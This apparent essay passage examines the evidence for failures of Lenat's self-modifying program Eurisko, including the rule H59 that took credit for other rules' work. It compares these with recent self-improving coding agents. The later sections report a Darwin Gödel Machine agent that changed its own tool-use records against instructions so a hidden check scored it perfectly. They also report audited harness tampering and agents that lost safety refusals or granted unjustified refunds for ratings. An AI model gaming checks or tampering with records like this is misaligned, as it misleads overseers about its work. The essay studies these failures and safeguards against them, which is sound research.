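Lenat's judgement could also introduce errors. He rewarded rules that he understood, which favoured rules that looked sensible, possibly at the expense of strange but useful ones. Eurisko once derived a rule from the failure of energy guns, which could not hit anything at long range. The rule was that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat says the main problem with energy guns was that armour stopped them, but he still considered the rule a good one. He may well have been right,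 but his approval was based on his own view of the game.

Lenat does not list the rules he removed. Some might have lost Worth and disappeared within a few more hours. Others might have misdirected the program for weeks or, like H59, never lost Worth at all. Lenat writes that Eurisko would eventually have corrected the errors he caught, but because he stopped them, he could not find out whether it would have. He could have tested this by starting two copies of the program from the same point and inspecting only one, but he describes no such comparison for the Traveller work.

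Eurisko discovered most of its number theory concepts itself, but Lenat later "hand-smoothed" these too. In one case he replaced a correct but slow method of factorising numbers with a fast one. Later work with those concepts therefore started from versions he had already improved.

### Failures told as anecdotes

Lenat describes most of the failures in a few sentences each, usually without code, dates or counts. His table of H13's specialised versions is the main exception.

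Lenat is unlikely to have invented these stories, because they showed a drawback of something he had argued for, giving heuristics access to the whole program. But he had reason to choose the memorable failures. A rule that learned to assign itself credit makes Eurisko look more capable than a list of ordinary Lisp errors would, even if the Lisp errors were far more common.

The stories could also change in retelling. Richard Forsyth retold Lenat's story of the rule against machine-made rules in "The Expert Systems Phenomenon", a chapter in a 1984 book on expert systems. The two versions differ in three ways:

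| | Lenat, 1983 | Forsyth, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | an ill-advised experiment by Eurisko | Eurisko's monitoring of its own performance |
| Reason for the rule | none | human rules tended to be better than Eurisko's |
| When Eurisko deleted the rule | among the first | first |

The difference in the last row matters because we can be certain the rule was harmless only if Eurisko deleted it first. Forsyth may have heard more details from Lenat, but he may also have added a reason and a neater ending himself. He used the story to illustrate what he called Eurisko's "rudimentary self-consciousness", and a program that judges its own rules inferior illustrates that better than a failed experiment does.

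The idea of a rule that destroys itself was older than either version. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization*, a piece of project text from April 1980, describes an imaginary heuristic that would destroy any unit that forced the program to keep too many running statistics, and adds that the rule might eventually apply to itself. This makes the later event easier to believe, because it was a predictable result of the design. But the project also had a similar story before the event, which could have influenced how Lenat remembered or told it.

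### A count from one surviving log

The logs of March 1981 are better evidence than the anecdotes because Eurisko printed them as it ran. They allow a rough check on the claim that most changes to heuristics were useless. In the first 217 tasks of Lenat's log for 20 March, Eurisko made 42 altered copies of H1, the rule that proposed specialising actions that were only sometimes useful. Sorting the copies by the slot that Eurisko changed gives these totals:

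| Part of H1 that changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| description in words | 8 |
| message printed for the user | 7 |
| Worth | 7 |
| list of H1's specialised versions | 4 |
| classes that H1 belonged to | 3 |
| conditions | 5 |
| conjectures it recorded | 5 |
| tasks it proposed | 3 |

The first four rows account for 26 copies, or 62 per cent. None of these would have applied to different situations from the original or made different proposals, though a different Worth could affect how soon Eurisko used the copy. Only 13 copies had changes to their conditions, conjectures or proposed tasks, and some of those changes were equally trivial. One edit to the conditions altered only a comment, which Lisp ignores. All five edits to the conjectures changed only how the program scored the claim or where it stored some of the details.

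This agrees with Lenat's general claim, but the failures are milder than his stories suggest. Most of the copies were harmless duplicates, and none damaged the program in these tasks. The count covers changes to a single heuristic in part of one run, so it can't show how common harmful changes were.

For each edit in this log, Eurisko printed a short summary of the change followed by the new code, and the two often disagree. In Task 153, for example, the summary gives H1-4 as the replacement for the name H1, but the code contains H1-2. Eurisko may have made separate random choices for the summary and the edit. Anyone who counted changes from the summaries alone would get some of them wrong.

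The log also gives a little information about how Worth changed. H1's Worth rose from 707 at Task 151 to 713 by Task 200. It was still 713 at Task 214, although Eurisko had made eight more copies in between, so H1 did not receive a fixed reward for every new copy.

Lenat stepped in during this run without waiting for the morning. At Task 118, the program got stuck in NoRepeatsIn, a function for checking that no element occurs twice in a list. Lenat interrupted the program several times and opened two heuristics in the editor, one of them the rule for deleting bad heuristics. He then printed the function, which he had last edited two weeks earlier:

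```
(COND ((MEMBER (CAR L) (CDR L)) NIL)
      (T (NoRepeatsIn (CDR L))))
```

The first line returns false if the first element appears again later in the list. Otherwise, the second line repeats the check on the rest of the list. The function has no test for the end of the list. With the list (1 2), it checks 1, then 2, then the empty list NIL. Since the CDR of NIL is also NIL, it goes on checking NIL forever. Any list without repeats would have caused this.

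Lenat added a line to NoRepeatsIn that returned true when the function reached something that was not a list cell. He then made Lisp return true from the stuck call, and the run moved on to the next task. The function that had called NoRepeatsIn included a check for work that was taking too long, but the program had not yet reached that check.

A person both caused and fixed this infinite loop. Lenat wrote in a 1983 paper that Eurisko could detect possible loops from its records of running times. He may have added or improved that ability after March 1981, but the log shows that it did not protect this run. The log also shows that faults in Eurisko could have causes other than self-modification. Without a log, it would be hard to tell a bug that Eurisko had introduced from one that Lenat had left in the code.

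### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism of AM

Other researchers had complained about the quality of Lenat's evidence before Eurisko became well known. *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), by G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna, made the most detailed criticism. It used AM as an example to argue that AI researchers often built impressive programs without stating clearly what ideas made them work, which left other people little to build on. Ritchie and Hanna compared the general claims in Lenat's thesis with its detailed descriptions and found that the two sometimes disagreed, for instance on how uniformly the program ran its heuristics. As a result, readers could not be sure how AM had made its discoveries.

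Lenat and Brown replied with their paper on why the two programs appeared to work. It gave a better explanation than the thesis had, but it also supported part of the complaint. Someone who relied on the thesis would have missed the role of Lisp, which Lenat later considered the main reason for AM's success.

Some later writers were more sympathetic to Lenat. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a guide to the literature, says that critics misunderstood AM because he described it in informal pseudocode. Haase called the criticisms careful and well thought out, but suggested that the critics might be theorists judging an experimentalist, and thought the field needed both.

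Ritchie and Hanna's objection applies at least as strongly to Eurisko. In his thesis, Lenat had told readers where to find AM's files on a Stanford computer and invited them to take a copy. But according to White_Flame, Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself, and papers about the program avoided the technical details. Readers could not check, for example, how Eurisko turned credit into Worth or how Lenat protected the meta-level. The objection is weaker against the claim that the failures happened. Lenat could have seen H59's Worth reach 999 and correctly found the cause, even if he never published enough for anyone else to reproduce the failure.

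At least one colleague assessed the project while it was active. Hayes-Roth (1983) wrote the three-page *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* in May of that year, and it is now among Edward Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford. A review from inside the laboratory is not fully independent, but it could show how much of Lenat's account his colleagues knew about at the time.

### Cyrano as a replication

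Haase came closest to repeating the work. He built the first version of his discovery program, CYRANO-0, almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko. Like Eurisko, it stored its knowledge in units whose conventions the program could represent. Lenat's papers therefore contained enough for an experienced programmer to build something similar, though Haase must have chosen many details himself.

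Haase's 1987 paper does not report a heuristic that stole credit, one that deleted machine-made rules, or damage to the running program. This is weak evidence against Lenat's account, because the paper is about how programs form concepts and does not systematically list CYRANO-0's failures. Haase also does not say how long he ran that version or how often it changed its own heuristics.

By then, Haase had also redesigned Cyrano in a way that gave such failures fewer chances to occur. The new version represented concepts as types, arranged from general to specific, and as mappings between them. It made new types by combining existing ones, and small procedures attached to each type ran whenever the program created or received an example of it. Haase describes the program's discoveries as new types and mappings, so they don't include rewritten heuristics. If Cyrano never produced something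 like H59, that would not show whether Eurisko could have.

Cyrano did face a problem similar to Eurisko's overly general rules, though it arose in concepts instead of heuristics. Some relations led it to form concepts so broad that they distinguished almost nothing. Haase added a test that measured how much of a random sample each concept in a proposed set included, and the program rejected the set if its concepts were too broad. Haase wrote that Cyrano had not yet advanced far enough to show how such a program should decide which new ideas to abandon.

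### The recovered source code

For forty years, nobody outside Lenat's circle could check his account against the program itself. When people asked him in later life, he said he had not kept a copy of AM or Eurisko. In November 2023, a few months after his death, White_Flame searched for the AM file names in Lenat's thesis. The search led to SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from the Stanford AI Laboratory's computer, where Lenat's directories contained AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. Earlier searches had not found them because the archive kept them behind a password until Lenat died.

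The AM files are now public as well. white-flame provides them, along with a link to the thesis, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. Researchers can now compare the thesis with the code, which Ritchie and Hanna could not do.

White_Flame thought Eurisko's code looked complete and described it as dense and often uncommented. In 2024, a user called seveno4 ran it with almost no changes in Medley Interlisp, a restored version of the Xerox system. seveno4's copy comes with short instructions for compiling and loading a file named EUR, then calling the function Eurisko with a number from 0 to 100 that controls how much it prints. It is therefore certain that the program existed and that at least one version still runs.

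How much the code can show about H59 and the protected meta-level depends on its date. In the log of 20 March 1981, Lenat reloaded a function from a file also called EUR, so the recovered version may come from about that time, though he could have used the same name for years. The program in the logs was at an early stage. Another run, on 24 March, began by defining 57 slots (Lenat 1981), whereas by 1982 more than a hundred attributes of heuristics alone had proved useful.

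H59 probably came later, judging by the rules' numbers. It does not appear in the first 230 tasks of the 20 March log, where the original heuristics have numbers up to 12. Lenat added three heuristics, H61, H62 and H63, by hand for the Traveller work, probably around 4 June 1981, when he created the unit for energy guns. If he numbered heuristics in order, H59 appeared between late March and the early summer of 1981.

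This dating is uncertain because the name of the machine-made rule H59 does not fit the pattern Eurisko used in March, when it gave altered copies of heuristics names like H1-11. Eurisko may have named entirely new heuristics differently, or Lenat may have renamed this one when he wrote about it.

If the recovered file does date from March 1981, it is too early to contain H59 or the protection Lenat added in response to such rules, so their absence would not count against his account. The later version that had them may be lost. Even a later file might not include H59, because Eurisko created the rule during a run and Lenat would have had little reason to save it once he understood what it did. The protected code would be more likely to survive, because he wrote it himself and needed it for every run.

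With a working copy of Eurisko, a researcher could test Lenat's explanation of H59 without finding the original rule. They could write a heuristic that only adds its own name to successful conjectures, give it an ordinary Worth of 500, and record every change to that number. If its Worth climbed towards 1000, the crediting system would have the weakness Lenat described. If it didn't, either that version scored heuristics differently from the one that rewarded H59, or Lenat's explanation was incomplete.

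## What the failures and fixes suggest about self-improving systems

A wiki entry on the forum LessWrong calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems, meaning systems that use their improvements to make further ones. If so, its failures could be relevant to later systems of this kind. They seem to suggest that a safeguard is not secure if the program can edit it, that a patch for one failure may not prevent the next, and that a program that can change more of itself can break in more ways.

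### Safeguards that the program can edit

The main support for the claim about safeguards is Lenat's response to H59, the rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries. He created a protected meta-level, which he would have had little reason to do if he had trusted ordinary safeguards.

Lenat does not report that any rule edited or deleted a safeguard, but accidental edits alone could have done so, given enough time. Suppose a program has 1,000 pieces of code, one of which is a safeguard, and each edit changes one piece at random. The chance that the safeguard is still untouched after n edits is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 50 per cent after 693 edits and about 5 per cent after 3,000.

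Eurisko's heuristics were safer than this calculation suggests. The program usually changed a copy of a heuristic and left the original in place, so a restraining rule could stay in effect while Eurisko tried a weaker version. Lisp functions lacked this protection when Eurisko directly replaced parts of its own code.

Editable safeguards were also useful. Four restrictions that Eurisko wrote for itself reduced the specialised versions of H13 from 298 to 39, although other heuristics could have edited all four. These restrictions prevented wasted effort, and no rule gained Worth by breaking them. A safeguard against false credit is more vulnerable, because the rules it restrains would score higher without it.

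### Patches made after a failure

The clearest case of a patch that did not cover the next problem comes from the Traveller tournament, where the organisers did the patching. Much of what Eurisko found there was loopholes, including one Lenat describes in the rules for crew losses. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough.

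Eurisko won the tournament again in 1982, even though the organisers had changed the rules. After the 1981 tournament, they banned repairs to damaged ships, which made Eurisko's unhittable ship almost worthless. According to Johnson, they also withheld the final 1982 rules until about a week before the event. But the new rules had loopholes of their own, and Eurisko still had general heuristics from the year before. It used one that favoured nearly extreme designs to create a ship with practically no defences, which filled a key role in the 1982 fleet. The organisers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won again, and he stayed away.

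The evidence from inside Eurisko is less clear. After H12′ failed, the program kept a ban on replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. That ban would not have stopped H13b, in which Eurisko replaced AND with TheFirstOf. However, Lenat does not say which failure came first, and H17, the rule Eurisko wrote after H13b, was broad enough to prohibit both edits.

Other fixes covered much more than one failure. Lenat's division of rules into small slots improved a whole class of edits. The four restrictions that Eurisko wrote prevented most of the useless versions of H13 but only one of the five harmful ones.

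Lenat tested those four restrictions together, so his figures do not show what each one contributed. Research on newer systems often has a similar gap. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that papers on self-improving agents report gains at the end of a run, which do not show whether a given edit addressed the failure that prompted it. It proposes using randomisation to measure each modification instead.

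### How much a program may change

Eurisko's failures were more serious when it edited deeper parts of itself. Bad heuristics mostly wasted time, while edits to Lisp functions introduced bugs and sometimes damaged the running program. Its attempts to rewrite the control loops always caused bugs.

A program that gains new kinds of edit can fail in more ways, almost by definition, because it can still make all its old mistakes. However, it does not necessarily fail more often. Suppose 10 per cent of a program's edits to heuristics cause errors, and the program then learns to edit slot definitions, where only 2 per cent do. If it divides its edits equally between the two, its overall error rate falls to 6 per cent.

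Eurisko also does not provide a fair comparison between shallow and deep edits. Much of the Lisp code was in large pieces that the program had no information about, but when functions were coded as units, its edits to them almost always made sense. The form of the code may therefore have affected the success of edits more than its depth did.

Eurisko's ability to change its heuristics also had benefits. Without it, the program could not have written restraining rules or corrected rules whose quick test was slower than their full test. A program with less freedom would have avoided some of the damage but depended on Lenat for every repair.

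### Whether this was an arms race

Lenat reports the H59 exploit, the difficulty of preventing it, and the protected code he added to stop it. He does not report that Eurisko ever got past this protection, so his account does not show an arms race in which each side keeps responding to the other. It is also unclear whether he tried a series of weaker defences first, because he refers only to safeguards "we might try to implement."

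LessWrong compares some of Eurisko's heuristics to viruses and gives the credit-claiming rule, H59, as its example. The comparison goes further than the evidence. H59 added its name to the records of other rules' work, which would have led Eurisko to use it more, but nobody reports that it copied itself as a virus does.

The tournament looks more like an arms race, though one between the organisers and a person using a program. The organisers changed the rules because of Eurisko's fleet, and Eurisko then designed a different fleet. It did so only because Lenat decided to enter again and set it to work on the new rules.

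### Weak selection, no aim and few cases

Eurisko may offer limited lessons because its bad rules faced little selection that might have made them better at exploiting the scoring. Lenat removed rules by hand each morning, and most of the altered copies in the surviving log differed only trivially from the original. Yet H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko made, so a rule could evidently get false credit without much selection. Getting past protected code would probably take more, so the lack of any report that Eurisko did this is only weak evidence that a system trying thousands of variants wouldn't.

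Eurisko also had no aim of evading anyone. Johnson wrote that H59 had "in effect" learned how to cheat, but a chance mutation could have produced the rule. H59 did nothing to hide its behaviour, and Lenat could find the cause by watching it run. This limits the comparison with more capable systems, because we can learn nothing from Eurisko about one that could predict an inspection and prepare for it.

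The small number of cases is a harder objection to answer. The case of the rule that took false credit shows that this can happen, but not how often, because Lenat does not say how many heuristics Eurisko had made by then. The rate would be 10 per cent if there were 10 heuristics and 0.2 per cent if there were 500. More stories from Eurisko would add little, because they would come from the same program and witness. Cases from separately built systems are more useful, and researchers have now reported some.

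### Undoing changes that bring no benefit

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed two general answers to the problem of harmful self-modification. One, the success-story algorithm, lets a program change itself and later undoes any change after which the program did not earn reward faster.

*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes a learner whose policy, the set of instructions that chooses its actions, can also influence how the policy changes. The learner occasionally receives a reward from its environment. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁ to vₖ be the times of the k changes that have survived so far, from oldest to newest. At each check, the algorithm requires:

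R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < … < (R(t) − R(vₖ))/(t − vₖ)

The first fraction is the average reward over the learner's whole life, and each later one is the average reward since a particular change. If the averages do not rise in this order, the algorithm undoes the newest change, and repeats this until they do or no changes remain.

Suppose a program earns 50 points in its first 100 minutes. It makes change A and earns 60 points in the next 100 minutes, then makes change B and earns 50 in the 100 minutes after that. The averages at minute 300 are:

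| Period | Reward | Reward per minute |
|---|---|---|
| whole run | 160 | 0.53 |
| since change A | 110 | 0.55 |
| since change B | 50 | 0.50 |

The average since B is lower than the average since A, so the algorithm undoes B. Change A stays for now, because 0.55 is higher than 0.53, but it has to pass again at every later check. An early change can also survive because it makes later ones more successful, so the method can reward "learning how to learn".

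If Eurisko's reward had come from outside, such as battles won per hour, the algorithm would probably have removed H59, which won nothing. But a useless rule can survive if a useful one follows soon after. Suppose a program earns 0.5 points a minute, H59 appears at minute 100, and a useful rule raises the rate to 0.8 at minute 110. By minute 200, the program has averaged 0.635 points a minute over the whole run, 0.77 since H59 appeared, and 0.8 since the useful rule appeared. The algorithm keeps both rules because each average is higher than the one before it.

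The method works only if the learner cannot corrupt the reward total, the clock, the saved copies of old code or the procedure that restores them. If a rule could write to the reward total, it could fake evidence of its own success, and the algorithm would keep the rule. Undoing a change to the code would not repair damage elsewhere in memory, such as the Lisp atoms that Eurisko overwrote, unless the system had saved those too.

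### Requiring a proof first

Schmidhuber's other answer was the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

*2006* (2007), a review of AI's past and future, explains that the machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, its software, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function. The utility function is a formula, chosen by the user, for what the machine should maximise. A part of the software called the proof searcher works systematically through pairs, each containing a possible proof and a program, until it finds a valid proof that using that program to rewrite the software would increase utility.

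*Gödel Machines* also requires the machine to prove that it would gain nothing by waiting and searching for a different rewrite. The paper therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, though only by the chosen utility function and assuming the axioms are true.

Unlike Eurisko after Lenat's fix, the Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, even its proof searcher, if it first proves that the change is worthwhile. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the machine's hardware stays fixed, and that it can rewrite its utility function only if the change scores better under the current one.

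*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes changing how an agent acts from changing its goals. Suppose an agent's goal is to win a game, and it could replace that goal with one that gives full marks for doing nothing. The replacement is bad by the standard of its present goal, because the agent would win fewer games. Eurisko never evaluated a change to a score this way before making it. Its Worth numbers were the standard, but they were also ordinary data that rules could affect.

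But a proof cannot correct a badly chosen utility function. If a user told a Gödel machine to maximise the sum of the Worth numbers in its memory, it could easily prove that writing 1000 in every Worth slot would raise that sum.

The requirement for a proof is also the machine's main practical problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial without restrictive assumptions. Even a seemingly useful change, such as giving a coding program a new testing tool, may confuse the program if it was built around a different tool.

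Eurisko's discovery about EQUAL shows how much such a proof could depend on details. It is easy to prove that testing EQ first never changes the answer, but the change saved time only because of a bug in Interlisp-D. A Gödel machine with axioms taken from the language manual would have had no proof that the change was worth making, because those axioms would not have included the bug.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

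Zhang and colleagues replaced proofs with tests in their Darwin Gödel Machine. The system produces coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. It starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can edit its own Python code, including its tools and the way it organises its work.

In each iteration, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent can be chosen. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if the agent does well. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

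Zhang and colleagues ran this process for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real software repairs, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent in a run of about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure that attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

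These gains extended beyond SWE-bench. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the system had never tested its ancestors on that benchmark. The agent also kept its advantage with a different language model.

Two comparisons in the same paper help show how much freedom is useful. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes and the improved agents could not make any. Progress also suffered when the system dropped the archive and always modified the latest version, because one poor change made the next improvement harder. With the archive, the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two that lowered the score before later ones raised it. A rule of keeping only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

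The agents could not change the language model and had no control over the archive or the choice of parents. They ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the researchers monitored the changes. For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest, an idea similar to one Lenat had reached more than 40 years earlier.

### A perfect score without a solution

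An appendix to the same paper describes a failure that resembles H59. The language model sometimes made up a tool's use and result instead of running the tool. Zhang and colleagues used their system to look for agents that prevented this. They scored each agent from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks. They hid the code that detected invented tool use from the agents that were rewriting themselves.

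One of the agents from the 150 iterations scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another, descended from the original agent through only two modifications, scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem at all. It had changed what its code recorded about tool use, despite instructions to leave those records alone, so the hidden check could no longer detect the fault.

In both this case and H59, the scoring code stayed as people had written it, and the false score came from the records it used. Keeping the code out of reach was therefore not enough. Zhang and colleagues found that such failures were more frequent when the agents could see the checking code, though they do not give the rates.

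The discoveries H59 took credit for were real, so Eurisko still had some good conjectures, whereas the agent with the perfect score had produced nothing of value on that task. Anyone who relied on the score alone would have chosen that agent over the one that had made real progress.

### Other agents that change themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of several recent systems of this type. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its program while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools for itself during a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. This could help with changes whose benefits appear only later, which the success-story algorithm is also designed to recognise.

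*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents rewrite the mechanism that generates new modifications. Eurisko's builders wanted something similar when they represented its control loops as units. Such edits are more likely to work in the newer system, because a language model has far more knowledge of programming than Eurisko had.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to check published runs of five systems for changes that broke rules of honest testing or record-keeping. They reported at least one such change in 18 to 85 per cent of iterations, depending on the system. In the runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, some of these changes appeared early and remained in the final best agent.

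The exact rates are doubtful. In trials with planted examples, the auditor found 75 per cent of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one edit in 48 per cent of changes containing ten such harmless edits. Ordinary harmless edits are probably easier to judge than the planted ones, which Wang and colleagues designed to resemble bad edits. Their definition also applies regardless of motive and includes incomplete or misattributed records, so a finding does not necessarily mean that an agent gamed its score.

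Agents can also become less safe while their scores improve honestly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow. Two of the tests measured how often an agent refused requests for harmful code, before and after it had adapted to ordinary programming tasks. The researchers then tried a simple fix, which was to add a cautionary instruction:

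| What the agent changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| memory of useful strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The new workflow looked harmless, but the step that combined its three answers tended to favor more detailed answers, which could also be more dangerous. The added instructions improved safety in both cases but did not restore it to its original level, so they are further examples of partial fixes.

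In another of their tests, a simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unjustified request for a refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Eurisko's restraining rules also generalised from single events, but the program guarded against this by giving each new rule only some chance of being obeyed. Shao and colleagues similarly told agents to treat memories as references instead of rules. In scenarios like this one, that instruction reduced the rate of unsafe responses from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

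These results show that all four parts of an agent can change for the worse. But the researchers tested the parts separately, so they did not find out whether changing all four at once is less safe than changing only one.

### Where the comparison with Eurisko fails

Eurisko made many of its edits by applying general operators to code it could interpret only through a few slots. A language model can read the code, the instructions and the test results, then write a change that fits all of them. This makes useful edits much more likely, but it could also make it easier to find a change that passes a check without doing the work, as the agent with the perfect score did. Eurisko's hit rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a modern agent's edits will succeed or fail.

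The systems also assign credit differently. Eurisko divided credit among hundreds of heuristics working together in one program, and H59 exploited the records of which rule had done what. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent as a whole, so an agent cannot raise its score by putting its name on another agent's work. But testing whole agents also allows a useless or harmful edit to survive if the same agent contains enough good ones.

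Finally, a bad edit could damage Eurisko while it was running, because its heuristics, scoring and control code shared one memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes a separate agent for each change and runs it in an isolated environment. If the new agent fails to run, the system discards it and the parent agent is unharmed. Lenat had to protect part of a program from the rest of it, which is harder than protecting a parent agent from a separate new one.
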